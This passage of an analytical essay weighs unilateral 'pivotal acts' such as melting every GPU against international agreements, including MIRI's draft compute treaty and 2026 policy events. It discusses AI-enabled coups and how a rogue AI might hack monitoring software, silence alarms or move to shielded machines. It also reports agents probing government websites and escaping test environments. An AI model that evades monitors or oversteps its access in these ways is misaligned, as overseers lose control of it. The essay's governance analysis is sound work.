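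One of Critch's critics compared the team to a fire brigade, which puts out the fire before asking for opinions because it would be absurd to hold a vote while the building burned. The critic applied this only to preventing human extinction, and thought that curing cancer, for example, could wait for wider agreement. But a fire brigade can act without a vote because people have already given it the power to break down doors. It also has to answer to a public authority afterwards, and the neighbours can usually see the fire for themselves. The team would have no such mandate, and many of the people it claimed to be rescuing wouldn't believe they were in danger.

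Lack of accountability may be the most serious of these problems, because it affects everything the team does afterwards. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seized power in the past needed help from many others, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. AI systems that do the same work could remove this protection. The paper's main concerns are AI that is loyal to a few leaders, secret loyalties built into AI, and small groups with sole access to the most powerful AI abilities.

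A team that was ready to melt the GPUs would have sole access to a very powerful AI that followed its orders. A commenter on Critch's post expected a power struggle over the AI, which the most ruthless person would tend to win. Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, so this is a prediction based on how power has worked before. The AI could be misused even if the team's members were excellent people at the start, because somebody wicked or foolish might eventually get control.

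Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. An engineering-only AI would be especially bad at refusing. It couldn't plan a propaganda campaign, but it could design a weapon, and it wouldn't understand whether the person asking for one was an elected minister or someone who had just seized power from one. It would miss this because it lacks the knowledge of people that it would need to manipulate its operators, which is meant to be a safeguard.

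Critch would prefer that other institutions control any hardware-destroying technology, but this would help only if those institutions were themselves accountable. The same commenter doubted that a government would stop after giving a powerful AI one limited task, and expected whoever held office to keep giving it orders until one was catastrophic. Davidson and his co-authors have a similar concern about heads of state, and recommend that several groups share access to powerful AI so that each can check the others.

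Another of Critch's readers proposed getting some consent in advance. Developers would sign a contract agreeing to stop their own projects if the first of them to build AGI asked them to, and the winner would promise to treat the rest well. The winner would then need force only against those who refused to sign or broke their word. Because developers would sign before they knew who would win, all of them would have a reason to want fair terms. But the contract names no one who could make the winner keep its promise once it had the most powerful AI in the world.

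## Is agreement among governments harder than acting alone?

A contract between AI developers would need somebody to enforce it, and governments are the obvious candidates. John Wentworth doubted that they would ever do so. In his reply to Critch, he said that a pivotal act is multiple orders of magnitude more likely to succeed if the plan is to act alone than if the plan is for all the major governments to carry it out. He said this held even after allowing for how others would react to the plan, and that it far outweighed every other consideration.

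"Multiple orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100. A probability can't exceed 1, so the claim can be true only if the chance of agreement is 1 per cent or less. If a team acting alone has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of agreement has to be 0.1 per cent or less. Wentworth would therefore have to show that agreement is close to impossible, not just unlikely.

The case for acting alone also depends on its having a reasonable chance of working. Suppose acting alone has a 1 per cent chance of success and agreement has a 0.01 per cent chance. Acting alone is then a hundred times as likely to succeed, but choosing it raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point. If fear of the plan makes rivals hurry and adds two percentage points to the risk of extinction, the plan does more harm than good. Yudkowsky couldn't see how anyone would realistically get into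 a position to carry out a pivotal act, so the chance of success may well be that small.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch contrasts a pivotal act with a pivotal process, in which several companies and states each bring about part of the same change. He accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act would be enough, and concludes that no single actor should attempt a strong one. He thinks a shared process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier, because nobody has to alarm everyone else or staff a laboratory with people willing to attack other companies' property.

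Critch doesn't claim that humanity will manage this. To make his case, he would have to name a change large enough to stop dangerous AI and show that willing actors would carry out each part and could finish in time. If even one actor with enough chips refused to take part, it might still build dangerous AI.

### The gain-of-function test

Wentworth's test case was gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. In 2022 the world still hadn't banned it, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and some frightening demonstrations of what it could do. Wentworth asked why demonstrations of AI would have more effect. He considered gain-of-function the easier problem, because people know what a plague looks like and no giant industry profits from the research. Yudkowsky also told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before trying anything harder.

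The United States has since restricted funding for gain-of-function research but hasn't banned the research. In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy requiring closer review of risky pathogen research funded by the government. A year later, just before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspended such funding at home until officials had written new rules, and required a strategy for research that doesn't use federal money. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted the same month doesn't ban the research either.

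One president halted much of this research by signing an order, which is more than Wentworth's argument might lead us to expect. But the order covers only US funding, and a later president can cancel it. The United States had already paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. Cutting federal funding would also do little about AI, because the leading developers don't depend on federal grants.

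One commenter thought governments might respond differently to AI, since a system that could overthrow a government threatens states as well as individuals. Another answered that COVID-19 had greatly strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China. The reply is fair, but a government could hardly dispute that an AI had just broken into its networks, while people still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

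Gain-of-function research is also only one case, and Wentworth chose it because it had failed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists many agreements that states did reach, including a ban on lasers designed to blind people and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Four countries nevertheless acquired nuclear weapons outside that treaty or after leaving it. Most people count the treaty as a success, but four exceptions would be far too many if one dangerous AI could kill everybody. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such precedents show states can make an agreement like theirs but don't show that it would work.

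### An immune system for the internet

Critch's example of a pivotal process is what he calls an "AI immune system". People would make the whole internet far more secure, including satellites and household devices, and install a network of the electromagnetic-pulse emitters he had proposed for emergencies, which would disable any hardware that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own territories. Critch asked readers to assume that the system would be enough, because he wanted to discuss how it might come about.

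When Critch first suggested emergency devices of this kind, Yudkowsky said the idea sounded "obviously impossible in real life", and offered to change how he spoke about pivotal acts if Critch managed it. He later asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He said nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch made it less vague.

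Other readers raised engineering problems. One pointed out that computers would have to do most of the monitoring because there would be far too much for people. Software complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI could probably be hacked, so the AI might silence the alarm, disable some emitters or move to shielded machines. Another thought that each emitter would in practice be a missile with a small warhead, so every false alarm would launch one, possibly at a target in China or Russia.

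These are good reasons not to build this particular system. They are weaker objections to sharing the work among states, which doesn't depend on pulse weapons or automatic launches. Governments could instead keep a register of the world's AI chips and have inspectors monitor how people use them.

### What MIRI's draft would do

Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and published their draft in November 2025. In it, the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

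The draft mainly limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller projects need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover training on a scale that companies had already reached. People could keep using existing models and could retrain them with up to 10^23 operations.

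A second set of rules bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. If better software kept cutting the computation needed for training to a third each year, inspectors would have to lower the limit to a single chip after about two and a half years to keep the same level of safety. Inspectors would interview researchers and might place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so this oversight may be feasible.

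Any group of chips larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would look for undeclared chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, satellite images, electricity data and informants. Scher and colleagues expect groups of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about groups of 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

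Groups with fewer chips are harder to find, but they also train more slowly. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the banned level of training in under three hours, 100 would need about 117 days, and 16 would need two years. Smuggled chips are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors found 99 per cent of them, between 1,000 and 10,000 would remain, and 1,000 in one place could finish a banned training run in 12 days. One such run probably wouldn't produce a dangerous AI, since the limit is deliberately low, but a hidden project could go on for years.

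Inspectors would then have to check how operators use the declared chips. They could install cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun work that operators said they had done. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors couldn't verify what a facility was doing, its operators would have to switch it off. Remote monitoring would need tamper-resistant hardware that might take two to five years to develop.

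Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state could take them against members or non-members. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was over. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

The weak point is cheating by the United States or China. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which has to approve any surprise inspection by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, and the two countries' intelligence agencies would keep watching each other. But if one country cheated, the other could respond only with sanctions, sabotage or an attack on a nuclear power.

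Scher and colleagues mention a way to strengthen this part but leave it out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. This is close to what Critch wanted from a shared emergency system, without the pulse weapons. However, it would work only on chips both countries knew about, and each would have to trust that hackers or a rogue AI couldn't reach the switch.

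### Compared with melting every GPU

| | Melting every GPU | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | AI chips, and perhaps the factories that make them | Large training runs and research into better methods |
| Consent | Nobody's | Member governments' |
| Duration | Until people rebuild or find a way around the machines | Unlimited, though members can leave with 12 months' notice |
| Force | Against every owner at once | Against members that cheat and countries that refuse to stop |
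| AI required | One that can design self-copying machines | None |

Timing may be the most important difference. A team planning to melt the GPUs has to wait until it has an extremely capable AI, and then has to trust it, whereas governments could start negotiating now. Treaties are slow, and the one that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals in 1991 took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Talks that slow would be hopeless if they began only when the first company reached AGI.

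Waiting would still make an agreement harder. The draft assumes that the models of August 2025 can't do much to advance AI research, so inspectors only have to stop people from training new ones. Once a model can do that research by itself, inspectors also have to control what people ask it to do, which is much more difficult. Scher and colleagues warned that delay could undermine their assumption, and developers have since released considerably more capable models.

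The draft agreement depends less on consent than it appears to. The United States and China could amend it without a vote by the other members. A member that left would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and others could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Countries that never joined would face the same threat. Chip owners and researchers would have to obey whether they agreed or not. Even so, governments would have negotiated the rules in public and could change them, which would not be true of the GPU-melting swarm.

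Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips. If countries decommissioned their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might take a decade or more to build what it needed, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They decided that this wasn't clearly worth losing today's AI, because they think inspectors can track chips and check how people use them. If inspection turned out to be unreliable, the case for destroying hardware would be stronger, but governments could do that by agreement too.

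The draft also answers the questions Yudkowsky put to Critch. The United States and China would be in charge, inspectors would do the monitoring, and countries that persisted would face air strikes. The plan is frightening, as Yudkowsky said any serious proposal would be. But if most countries join, force would be used against a few countries instead of everyone who owns a GPU.

### Why MIRI changed course

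According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI worked on the theory of intelligent agents from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) dates MIRI's turn towards policy to mid-2023. Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide shutdown in *Time* magazine in March 2023, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. MIRI has since described its objective as convincing major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI everywhere.

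MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* gives two reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and "relatively speaking" more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

The first reason counts directly against a pivotal act, because the act needs a powerful AI that does what its operators intend. But accepting this reason doesn't mean conceding to Critch. Someone could support a treaty only because alignment is hard, and still believe that acting alone would have been right if alignment had been easier.

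The second reason counts only slightly against Wentworth's comparison, because an agreement can become the best option as the alternatives get worse and still be unlikely. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their draft doesn't yet exist.

Barnett and Scher come closer to addressing the original argument, because one of their scenarios is a government acting alone. In it, the United States races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. They rate the risks of losing control of the AI, war and lasting tyranny as high. For an internationally agreed halt, they rate the first two risks as low and the risk of tyranny as medium. The ratings are their own judgements, and a national project differs from a small team with a secret swarm. But the team would also have to align its AI in a hurry and turn a technical lead into lasting control without starting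 a war. MIRI's staff have reached a conclusion close to Critch's, mainly because they think the technical part of acting alone is too hard.

### The evidence from 2026

In 2022 this was an argument about what governments and companies might do. Some of them have since had to make decisions.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its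 agents had probed US government websites.

Many members of the public want to go further. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely.

The American government has resisted binding limits. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) describes Trump's position at the end of September. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies will have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't limit training or apply to companies that haven't signed. On 4 October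 Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which makes one official responsible for the subject, but it isn't clear from the appointment what he will restrict.

However, talks with China have begun. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November.

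Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which an agreement might develop. The first is incomplete, since the United States and China haven't started tracking chips together. The second includes a secure channel between American and Chinese officials. The third includes agreed limits on training, with tested ways of checking them, and neither government has publicly accepted any such limits.

Rival governments are discussing superintelligence by name, and the heads of leading companies have said publicly that somebody should slow them down. This is weak evidence that an agreement is coming, because governments often talk for years without limiting anything. It is stronger evidence that an agreement is not as unlikely as Wentworth's argument requires. Developers' systems alarmed influential outsiders in the summer of 2026, roughly as Critch had predicted. But he also expected the outsiders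 to respond with regulation, and in Washington they have so far accepted promises instead.

No comparable evidence has appeared for acting alone. That doesn't prove much, because a team with such a plan would keep it secret. But the leading developers spent part of 2026 trying to keep their own agents inside test environments, and a company that can't yet do that is far from being able to trust an AI to melt only the GPUs.
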